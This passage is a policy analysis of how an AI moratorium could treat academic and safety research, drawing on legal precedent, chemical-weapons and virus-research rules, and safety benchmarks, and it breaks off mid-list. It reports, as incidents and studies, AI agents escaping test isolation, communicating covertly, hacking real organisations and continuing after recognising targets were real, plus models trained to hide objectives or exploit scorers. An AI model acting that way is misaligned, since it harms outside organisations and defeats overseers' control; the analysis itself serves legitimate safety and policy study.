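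Only one court has directly considered the doctrine. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to publish an article that claimed to reveal the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop it, and the judge agreed, reasoning that people must be alive to benefit from free speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing the information. No higher court ruled on the case, so the doctrine's constitutionality remains unsettled.

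*The Progressive* is a weaker precedent for banning AI research than it appears. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) write that a law classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 the government could point to the known effects of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the government more evidence, but running systems caused that harm. A paper on a better optimiser harms nobody until someone uses it to train a dangerous model, so the harm is hardly immediate. A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because it can't override the US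 Constitution.

Daniel Bernstein's case is closer to what a university would face. He wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, and in the 1990s US arms-export rules required him to get a licence. He complained that he could not teach the algorithm, present it at conferences or publish it, activities similar to those on the MIRI draft's list of forbidden support. A district court agreed that the rules restrained his speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court and doesn't bind other courts. Mark and Scher still conclude from it that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write for other people to read, and probably doesn't protect weights, which only a machine can use.

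The government would also find it easier to defend a permit system for training or releasing models. According to Mark and Scher, it would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. An American university might therefore need permission to train a large model and be forbidden to publish its weights, but still be free to publish a paper on how to train the same model with a third of the computation. If the moratorium lasted more than a few months, publishing the paper could undermine it more than releasing the model would.

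Some historical evidence suggests that secrecy can work. Before the United States entered the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher describe this episode as the beginning of scientific secrecy in the field. But the physicists were a small group who kept the secret voluntarily because they feared a particular enemy. AI researchers are far more numerous and don't agree that their work is dangerous, and a competent student can test many of their ideas on a single server.

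Governments could begin by withdrawing grants from work on general-purpose training methods. This would be less drastic than banning papers and raise fewer constitutional problems, and it would probably persuade many academics to change topic. It wouldn't affect company laboratories, which don't need the grants. The United States did something similar in 2014, when it stopped funding certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make viruses more dangerous. Scher points out that this paused only government funding, though people often describe it as a pause on the research.

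### Exempting universities or exempting research

The EU's AI Act already exempts some research by anyone, including companies and universities. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

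The exemption in Article 2(8) is reasonable in a law mainly concerned with products, since an unreleased product harms few consumers. A similar exemption in a moratorium would permit almost everything the moratorium was meant to stop. A company could train a model of any size and call it development, and the danger that most worries proponents would exist before the company sold anything.

New York's RAISE Act imposes safety duties on the largest AI developers. In the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, since amended, accredited colleges and universities did not count as large developers "to the extent that" they were engaging in academic research. A university that ran a commercial AI service would have lost the exemption for that part of its work. To prevent evasion, the bill treated a company as the large developer if a university transferred all its rights in a frontier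 model to that company. However, the clause might not have covered a university that kept some of the rights and licensed the model to a company.

Exempting institutions makes the rule easy to apply, because an inspector can look up whether a university is accredited and academics know whether they are covered. But a company could fund a laboratory on campus, give its staff joint appointments and obtain the results. The exemption would also exclude independent researchers and non-profit institutes doing the same work as professors. Mark and Scher think academic research has the firmest constitutional protection, but they still want permit systems to cover powerful models from universities as well as companies.

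Exempting an activity rather than an institution removes the incentive to move work onto a campus, but someone must then judge what the activity is. That is fairly easy for a hospital study that fine-tunes an existing model, and much harder for a project described as "understanding how models learn". Requiring both a university and academic research, as New York's bill did, is harder to evade than either test alone, because a company would need a real university and a plausible academic project.

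The main risk in exempting accredited universities that publish openly is legitimate research, rather than evasion. A professor could follow the rules and publish a better training method, which every AI company in the world could then use. A moratorium meant to last for years would need to define its exemption by activity, allowing people to study and apply existing models up to a limit on computation, and treat research on training methods separately wherever it takes place. Universities could still get faster decisions. The MIRI draft would already let the technical body presume approval for designated kinds of work between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and that presumption could be extended to academic projects that use only established methods.

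## Safety research, and when it builds the thing it studies

Manheim exempted safety research only if it did not involve "building dangerous systems".

That condition leaves two things open. "Building" normally means training, so researchers who did harm by running a model that somebody else had trained would not have broken the condition. It also doesn't settle whether safety researchers could work with a model that is safe on an isolated computer but dangerous anywhere else. Many models are like this, and safety researchers would often want to work with them.

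### Three questions to ask of a project

An official who had to decide whether a project met the condition could ask:

- Does the project need a new model, or will an existing one do? Even a short fine-tuning run makes a new model for this purpose, because it can change how the model behaves.
- Would the model be dangerous if it escaped from the researchers' control or somebody stole it?
- Could the experiment harm people outside the laboratory while it runs?

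The table applies these questions to six common kinds of safety research.

| Project | Needs a new model | Dangerous if it escaped or somebody stole it | Can do harm while it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | No | There is no model | No |
| Interpretability of an existing model | No | As dangerous as it already was | Hardly, if the model has no tools |
| Model organism | Yes, though brief fine-tuning is enough | Depends on the original model and the trait | Only if it can act outside the laboratory |
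| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Usually not | As dangerous as it already was | Yes, if the model can use tools |
| Oversight method tested on a stronger model | Only if no existing model is strong enough | Yes, if it is stronger than existing models | Yes, if the model can use tools |
| Large model trained by a supposedly safer method | Yes | Yes, if the method fails | Yes |

Theoretical research needs no permission on any of these grounds. A researcher trying to prove under what conditions an AI system would let people switch it off needs only a whiteboard, and the work produces no AI system that someone could steal.

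Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's output from its internal workings, is nearly as easy to allow. The main risk is that copies of a model could be stolen. If a company gave the parameters of a closed model to ten university groups, a thief would have ten more places to try, some less secure than the company. The groups could avoid this by running their analyses on the company's machines.

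Interpretability researchers can also change what a model does without training it. Scher and colleagues note that people can sometimes find and activate features inside a model that correspond to particular outputs. A researcher might suppress whatever makes a model refuse harmful requests. The parameters on disk would stay the same, so an inspector comparing files would find an existing system, even though the model would behave like a different one during the experiment.

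### Model organisms

Biologists use fruit flies and mice as model organisms because they are convenient to study. AI safety researchers have borrowed the term for a model they deliberately train to have a harmful trait so that they can study the trait.

Safety researchers sometimes build the thing they study because they need a known answer to test their methods against. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective, which was to exploit errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, did not.

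A harmful trait can also be much broader than the training data suggests. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should rule over humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. An official reading the plan for this experiment would probably have classified it as a study of bad programming.

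Such experiments need very little computation. Betley and colleagues also used an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. If their 6,000 examples averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them would take:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The undeclared cluster of 16 H100s that the MIRI draft allows could do this in under a minute. A much larger experiment, fine-tuning 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, would take:

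6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This would take the same cluster about 44 minutes. It is less than 1/200 of the 10²² FLOP that the draft leaves unmonitored, and no other proposal discussed so far sets a lower compute threshold.

A model fine-tuned with little computation can still be dangerous, though. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples took 150,000 times as much computation to train as this fine-tuning would. Nearly everything it can do, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry, comes from that original training, and the fine-tuning mostly changes how it uses those abilities. A compute threshold is a rough guide to how much ability a training run adds, so it is almost no help in judging a run that adds none but turns existing abilities to a harmful end.

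Theft of the organism adds to the danger mainly when the original is a well-guarded closed model and the researchers keep their version somewhere less secure. Otherwise, a thief could have taken the original and given it the same trait in 44 minutes, and would not need to steal anything if the original was open-weight. The danger of escape depends much more on the trait. A model trained to resist shutdown might tend to copy itself to another computer, but a model that writes insecure code has no particular tendency to do so.

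Researchers can reduce the danger by using the weakest model that shows the trait, cutting it off from tools and the internet, and deleting it afterwards. But a model that is bad at deceiving people is easy to catch, and catching it may teach researchers little about catching a skilled deceiver. To test whether a detection method works on the best existing models, they would eventually have to make a model organism from one of them. A moratorium could reasonably permit this, but it would need a rule based on which model the researchers start from and what they train it to do, since a compute threshold would not cover the project.

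### Tests that harmed outsiders

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks. A moratorium would probably require more of these tests, because officials would have to know which existing systems were safe to leave in use.

In July 2026, evaluations of this kind at OpenAI led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the company was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. The intrusion began on 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect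 it with its own tests until nine days later.

The model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had trained for research and never intended to release. Copies of it working on separate tasks had found ways to communicate without permission and shared what they learned. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks the copies discussed came from those 198. Evaluators learn most about the limits of a model's abilities from the hardest tasks, and here those tasks also prompted the most dangerous behaviour.

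The trouble began well before the July tests. An agent first left a message for other agents during a training run on 12 May, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

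OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and Anthropic published its findings on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that the test environment had no internet connection, which both Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment, wrongly believed.

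In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. This happened over four runs, and in each the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another case, Mythos 5 made harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest of the three models, an internal one, also broke into a company's application, but it stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the difference, because these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

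Six of the 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. That rate can't be used to predict the next accident, because the six runs shared a mistake about the internet connection that could have affected thousands of runs or none. The delay in noticing the harm is more worrying. The earliest incidents dated from April, Anthropic found them in late July, and neither of the two victims it had managed to reach by then had detected anything.

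Both companies used existing models and built no dangerous system for these tests, so Manheim's condition, read literally, would have allowed all of them. A better condition would cover harm done while a test is running, even if the model is years old and unmodified.

One remedy is to leave a model's safeguards on during these tests. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. But it removes them to measure what the underlying model can do, since a thief or a careless developer would also be using the model without them. With the safeguards on, evaluators would mostly learn how well the safeguards work. Better isolation avoids this problem but makes the tests less realistic, since real attackers have the internet. Anthropic has asked for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. A moratorium would strengthen the case for isolation,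 because companies would no longer be in a hurry to finish testing before a release.

OpenAI has quarantined the parameters of the model that led the attack. Safety researchers have good reason to study it because it developed harmful behaviour that nobody intended, whereas a model organism has a trait that somebody chose. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, have already investigated how the agents behaved. If a moratorium began tomorrow, this model would be an existing system that people could study without building anything. It would still need far stricter handling than most new models a university might train.

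### Research that needs stronger models

Oversight researchers look for ways people can supervise AI that is better than they are at a task. Much of this work can use existing models. Researchers can have a weak model, standing in for people, supervise a stronger one, and repeat the experiment with a series of stronger models.

Suppose the supervisor catches 90% of the errors of a slightly stronger model but only 60% of those of a much stronger one. The method will probably fail on superintelligence, and researchers can learn this without building one. If the supervisor catches 90% throughout, the result is harder to interpret, because the method might still fail at a level of ability that no existing model has reached. A moratorium would therefore let researchers discard many bad methods but could leave them unsure about the good ones.

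They could settle the matter by training a stronger model, and some opponents of a pause argue that safety research can't get far without doing so. Scher and colleagues conclude the opposite, because they expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, nobody should run the most informative experiment until there are strong independent reasons to expect it to succeed. A critic can fairly reply that such reasons may never arrive, in which case the moratorium would never end.

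The same difficulty is greater when a company wants to train a large model by a method it believes is safer. The company claims an exemption on the grounds that the method is safer, which is what the training run is supposed to test. If it already had good evidence that the method worked at that scale, it would learn little from the run, and without that evidence the run might produce a dangerous system. The term "safety research" accurately describes the company's purpose but doesn't help an official decide whether to allow the run.

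A company could try its method on a small model first, since the MIRI draft would not require approval for a run below 10²² FLOP. If the method made the small model less reliable, there would be no reason to try it on a larger one. If it worked, officials could let the company use ten times as much computation, then check the result and decide whether to allow another tenfold increase. They could not ordinarily permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the company could test its method at two larger scales but never at the scale of recent frontier models.

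The most ambitious proposal is to build AI that can do the safety research itself. This was the aim of OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team and is a focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Scher and colleagues concede that it might work if companies were much more cautious, but call it an irresponsible gamble. They doubt that the first human-level systems could solve the problem quickly, and more capable systems that had a better chance would be more dangerous to create. Researchers would also have to trust the systems or be able to get useful work from them without trusting them.

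Using an existing model as a research assistant doesn't raise this problem, and it would be odd for a moratorium to forbid it. But training a more capable model to be a better research assistant is AI development, whatever the company plans to use it for.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention permits

Other fields have had to let people handle dangerous things to protect against them. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but allows countries to keep small amounts of the most dangerous agents, called Schedule 1 chemicals, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Protective work includes testing gas masks, detectors and antidotes. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the limits.

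| Where the limit applies | Maximum quantity | Protective work | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole country | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in a year | Allowed | Depends on the facility |
| Its single small-scale facility | Within the country's 1 tonne | Allowed | Required |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kg a year | Allowed | Required |
| Each other research, medical or pharmaceutical facility | 10 kg a year | Not allowed | Required above 100 g a year |
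| Each small laboratory | Under 100 g a year | Not allowed | Not required |

The annex also limits reaction vessels in the single small-scale facility to 100 litres each, and those over 5 litres to a combined 500 litres. A country must declare a new facility at least 180 days before work starts there, and must agree on inspection procedures before the work begins.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a medical laboratory can make 90 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical in a year without declaring it, but it cannot make any to test a gas mask. The treaty allows production for protective purposes at only two facilities in each country, both open to inspection. Its drafters evidently thought defensive work could still be dangerous, perhaps because people who study how to stop a nerve agent learn a good deal about how to use one.

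Advocates of a moratorium tend to assume the opposite, that safety research deserves lighter treatment because its purpose is good. They could instead follow the treaty's example, letting any university study weak models freely but confining the most hazardous safety research, such as making model organisms from the strongest models, to a few declared and inspected sites. The hazardous research could then continue, and would be easier to supervise than if it were spread over hundreds of laboratories.

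The treaty's limits on quantity would not work for AI models. Limiting the amount of nerve agent a laboratory holds limits the harm a thief could do with it, but a thief who copies a model once can copy it any number of times. At one byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. A moratorium would instead have to limit how capable a laboratory's models are and who has access to them.

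Inspectors at a chemical plant also know what they are looking for, because a chemical has a fixed structure and its place on the schedule doesn't depend on how it behaves in tests. With an AI model, inspectors may need a dangerous-capability evaluation to find out whether the strictest rules apply, so some hazardous testing has to happen before the model is classified. Unlike nerve agents, AI agents may also look for a way out of containment, as OpenAI's in effect did.

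### The pause on virus research

The US pause on funding for gain-of-function experiments is a closer parallel to a moratorium on AI, because it stopped research that many of its defenders considered protective. It began on 17 October 2014, after safety failures at government laboratories. HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), a set of answers from the US health department, explains that the pause applied to influenza and to the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The government would not release new money for work that might reasonably be expected to make any of these viruses more harmful to mammals or more likely to spread between mammals through the air.

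The government still let scientists test naturally occurring viruses, study isolated genes, run computer models and monitor influenza outbreaks, as long as none of this was likely to produce a more dangerous virus. Proposals for an AI moratorium contain similar exemptions, with existing models corresponding to natural viruses and theoretical work to computer modelling.

The line still covered work with a plausible protective purpose. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* reports that no small animal was suitable for studying MERS in its natural form, so researchers had to adapt the virus before they could use such animals to study the disease and develop drugs. Making a virus better at sickening mice makes it more harmful to a mammal, even if it is no more harmful to people.

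The government therefore let the head of the agency that funded a project exempt it by determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. In December 2017, Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that the NIH's director, Francis Collins, had later put the number of paused studies at 21 and said that 10 of them had received funding through exemptions.

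Slightly under half of the paused studies got an exemption. That could mean the process successfully separated necessary experiments from the rest, or that the original pause covered too much. Experts disagreed about which experiments were necessary. Collins called the research important for identifying threats and developing countermeasures. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, thought such experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic and could cause one by accident.

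The pause also lasted much longer than planned. Officials intended the review behind it to take 12 months, but NIH did not lift the pause until 19 December 2017, 38 months after it began. Even then, officials had not decided what to do about a handful of the halted influenza and MERS studies, according to UW–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*.

The policy that replaced the pause required a federal panel to review such research before the government funded it. Applicants had to show that no equally effective and less risky method could answer their question. Lipsitch objected that only a dangerous experiment can answer some questions, so the rule would allow those experiments. The same objection applies to safety research on AI. A company may be unable to test its safer training method without a large model, and an official who could consider only that would have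 to approve the project. The official must also be able to refuse if what the test would teach isn't worth the risk.

The comparison has limits. Virologists had some basis for predicting which changes would make a known virus more dangerous, while Scher and colleagues write that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it. A test of what researchers can "reasonably" expect would therefore excuse a lot in AI, because developers could often truthfully say they had not expected the result.

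Defenders of the virus experiments also argued that evolution would eventually produce dangerous strains anyway, so scientists should study them first. But stronger AI models appear only if people train them, which a working moratorium would prevent. The argument for studying a dangerous system early would then rest on the possibility that somebody was cheating, or on preparing for the moratorium's end. Both are weaker reasons than the near-certainty that influenza will keep mutating.

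### Who would certify a project

Article VIII of the MIRI draft explicitly protects research on specific applications, but it has no clause for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Most alignment research may fall outside the article's restrictions anyway, but officials ruling on doubtful cases would have no instruction to treat it favourably.

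The omission is surprising because Scher and colleagues make the end of the agreement depend partly on this research. One possible condition they list for lifting the restrictions is that the alignment field has a record of solving problems over several years. The field could not build that record if officials refused or delayed too many projects. A clause could at least require officials to decide within a fixed time and give reasons.

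Other parts of the draft are poorly suited to research on deliberately harmful models. The technical body could halt a training run over worrying behaviour, but in a large model-organism experiment that behaviour would be the sign that the experiment was working. If the body asked for a copy of the finished model, there would be one more place it could be stolen from. Neither rule would affect small model organisms, because nobody would monitor their training.

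Developers know their models best, but they have an interest in approving their own projects, and OpenAI's experience suggests that even a company acting in good faith may not know what its teams have seen. Outside organisations such as METR have less at stake, but so far they have mostly come in afterwards, and they depend on the companies for access. In the virus pause, the heads of the agencies that had funded the research decided on exceptions, and they might have been reluctant to conclude that they had made a mistake. The MIRI draft would let the head of the technical body grant special permissions, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Each government could then block the other's safety research, or at least learn a good deal about it from the application.

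Certifiers will have to examine more than a written plan. Anthropic's evaluations would have looked acceptable on paper, since both Anthropic and Irregular believed the models had no internet access. A certifier would have found the mistake only by testing the connection. It would make sense for the certifiers to be security specialists who try to get out of the test environment themselves before anyone puts a capable model in it.

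Nobody could repeat this for every experiment. A company may carry out more than a hundred thousand evaluation runs, and a review lasting several months is too long for a fine-tuning job that takes 44 minutes. Certifiers could instead approve a laboratory, as happens under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and set limits on the strongest model it may work on and the traits it may train into a model. Within those limits, its researchers could run experiments without asking again. They would need separate approval to train a model more capable than existing ones or to let a model act outside the isolated environment.

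## Whether safety research can be separated from capability research

A single project can be both safety research and capability research, because safety research is defined by its aim and capability research by its result. Safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable or controllable, or to find out how dangerous they are. Capability research produces AI that can do more, or that costs less to train to a given level. A certifier who checks only whether an experiment is dangerous could approve one that harms nobody but helps somebody build a stronger model.

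Some critics of a moratorium conclude that no exemption for safety research could work. Others think the exempt research would achieve little, because it needs the models that a moratorium forbids. Nora Belrose argued both points in September 2023.

### The case for inseparability

The argument that an exemption can't work has four steps:

1. Methods that make models safer usually make them more capable too.
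2. Officials can't allow one effect and forbid the other, because both come from the same training.
3. If officials forbid these methods, most safety research stops.
4. If they allow them, capability research continues under another name.

Belrose was mainly worried that safety research would stop. She listed recent successes in alignment and conceded that some or all of them might also have made models more capable. She took this as support for her view that alignment and capability research were "almost inseparable", and doubted that alignment research could flourish while capability research was paused.

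The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model fresh from pre-training only continues text, and may answer a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers ask people to compare pairs of its answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If answers A and B score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

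1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

A lead of two points means a chance of about 88%. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until it writes answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

People comparing a language model's answers tend to prefer a refusal over a recipe for poison, and a correct tax calculation over a wrong one. The reward model learns both preferences from the same comparisons, so training with it makes the language model more useful as well as better behaved, even if its developers intended only to improve its behavior.

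Under the MIRI draft, a company could probably keep using this method on its existing models, within the cap on post-training. But it might not have been allowed to invent the method during the moratorium, because Article VIII restricts better ways of training general-purpose systems if they significantly raise capabilities. A moratorium that began ten years ago with the same rules might have blocked one of the most useful safety methods yet found, which supporters should count as a real drawback.

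But the example probably overstates how much the two kinds of research overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is famous because companies adopted it, and companies adopt methods that improve their products. A method that made models safer without making them more useful would have attracted less attention.

### What the benchmarks show

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that varied most between models. This gave each model a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

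Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The table gives some of their results, all scored so that higher means safer.

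| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in oversight research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering graduate science questions, used in oversight research | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
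| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could improve its scores on these just by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

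Whether safety research can be separated from capability research can depend more on the metric than on the topic. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across language models, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. Another, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, correlated at only 20.1%. A laboratory could therefore report a better Brier score without having made its model's confidence more trustworthy.

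These figures support the inseparability argument less than they seem to. They show that more capable models do better on many safety tests. The argument depends on the reverse, that making a model safer makes it more capable, and comparing finished models can't establish that. The study also left out interpretability, among other fields, because it had no well-established benchmarks. The models it tested are now old, with Mixtral 8x22B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 among the strongest.

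Later tests have found a weaker link between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared models from the same organisation and found that the correlation between the two was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. On a scale from −1 to 1, it averaged −0.14 for a measure of misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks. After adjusting for capability, the developer's identity accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the misalignment rankings and over half in the jailbreak rankings. So safety depends a good deal on something other than capability, and developers seem to control it.

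*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in everyday situations, also shows that capability can rise with little or no gain in safety. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on average for avoiding harm. Two similar steps within Google's Gemini family added about 0.6 points of capability and at most 0.11 points of safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of AI agents, reports that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvement alone would predict.

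The most direct test is to make a model safer and see whether it also becomes more capable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured both effects for ten kinds of misbehaviour. With the best method for each, general knowledge scores held steady or rose in eight cases, and school mathematics scores did so in seven. The models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten. The tests were too small to detect changes of less than about 11 points. The researchers had rejected methods that clearly lowered capability, which favoured methods that raised it, yet the results still don't look like those of capability research.

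How far safety research can be separated from capability research depends on the kind of work. Removing a model's knowledge of weapons reduces its capabilities, and making it resist jailbreaks rarely helps it solve harder problems. Training on human preferences often does help, and so may research on supervising stronger models, known as "scalable oversight". Ren and colleagues report the criticism that scalable oversight is just late-stage capability research, since a company would need it to train a superhuman model.

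Officials could therefore exempt the kinds of safety research that have little effect on capability and review the rest case by case. They would need measurements to decide which kinds to exempt, because Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments about a field were a poor guide to its correlation with capability.

A moratorium would also change which safety problems are worth studying. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* advises concentrating on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. During a halt there would be no larger models, so safety researchers would also have to work on problems such as truthfulness, which now improves as models grow.

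### Whether current models are enough

Belrose also argued that safety research depends on feedback. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, she wrote, so researchers must watch it fail, correct it and try again. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align "pretty well", so research would stall with little left to correct.

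Belrose supported this with history. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran small reinforcement learning experiments. She thought this work had achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She called this period the last "pause" and expected another pause to have the same result.

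Company researchers make a similar case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the only way he knows to solve the alignment problem is to iterate, learn early and limit the number of times developers must succeed on the first attempt. Chen and colleagues, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new in the strongest models or seemed too minor in weaker ones to test. A researcher without access to the newest models would miss these failures.

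The historical comparison is weak, though, because researchers under a moratorium would keep all existing language models, including capable ones that researchers before 2020 didn't have. Belrose also assumed that a real pause would not be international. Research on old models would fall behind if companies elsewhere kept building stronger ones, but not under a global halt.

Rob Bensinger's comments on Manheim's post in 2023 suggest a blunter reply. Much of what he wrote rests on the premise that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI in the near future, humanity will almost certainly die. If so, what researchers could learn from such a system doesn't justify building it. This argument shows only that building the system would be worse than limiting research to weaker models, not that research on weaker models would succeed. It also leaves open whether to allow models stronger than today's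 but well short of that danger. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller will reject the premise and therefore the reply.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts more of the objection. He thinks a halt should leave room for research on real AI systems, and considers this research the main reason for a halt. He prefers repeated checks to a single long pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard at each level of capability before moving to the next, so researchers would get stronger models, but only after showing they could handle the current ones.

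This would be easier to arrange within one country than between rivals. To approve the next step, an international body would have to examine the developer's methods. Carlsmith expects the United States, for example, would assume that anything it showed to Chinese staff would leak. Sharing safety research poses a milder form of the same problem, since the results can also reveal how a company trains its models.

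He also roughly estimates how much progress would justify waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of losing control of AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. If research on existing models did stall, the yearly reduction would fall towards zero and continuing the halt would no longer be justified. Belrose's objection is therefore a better argument against a very long moratorium than against starting one.

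Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid the problem of access. According to Carlsmith, they would use a moratorium to make people more intelligent and leave alignment to those people. He expects most versions of this plan to take more than a decade, because biological research is slow and the enhanced researchers would still need time to work on alignment.

Belrose's objection is much weaker now than it was in 2023, because current models are far more capable and misbehave in more serious ways. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially better aligned. The models that broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026 clearly could be. In its later assessment of those incidents, Anthropic admits that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests, including a hacking exercise with a deliberate setup error that makes it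 impossible to solve within the rules. Researchers could spend years finding out why the models behaved as they did and why the checks missed it, without training a more capable model.

The same assessment gives the companies some support. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common across its successive models, and it suspects that newer training environments were responsible. Developers evidently learn by building successive models. But if the training environments caused the improvement, researchers could try them on an existing model. The access argument is strongest for failures that no current model shows, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

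### Automated safety research

Stronger models can also do some of the research themselves now. In 2023 an exemption for existing systems gave safety researchers models to study, and it now gives them research assistants as well. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to correct safety failures with minimal human help. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied the idea to scalable oversight, using agents to study how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers.

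The August study by Chen and colleagues covers the widest range of failures. For each one, such as deception or sycophancy, they set five agents to work in parallel, all running Claude Opus 4.8. Other agents first surveyed the literature. Each research agent then repeatedly:

- proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results;
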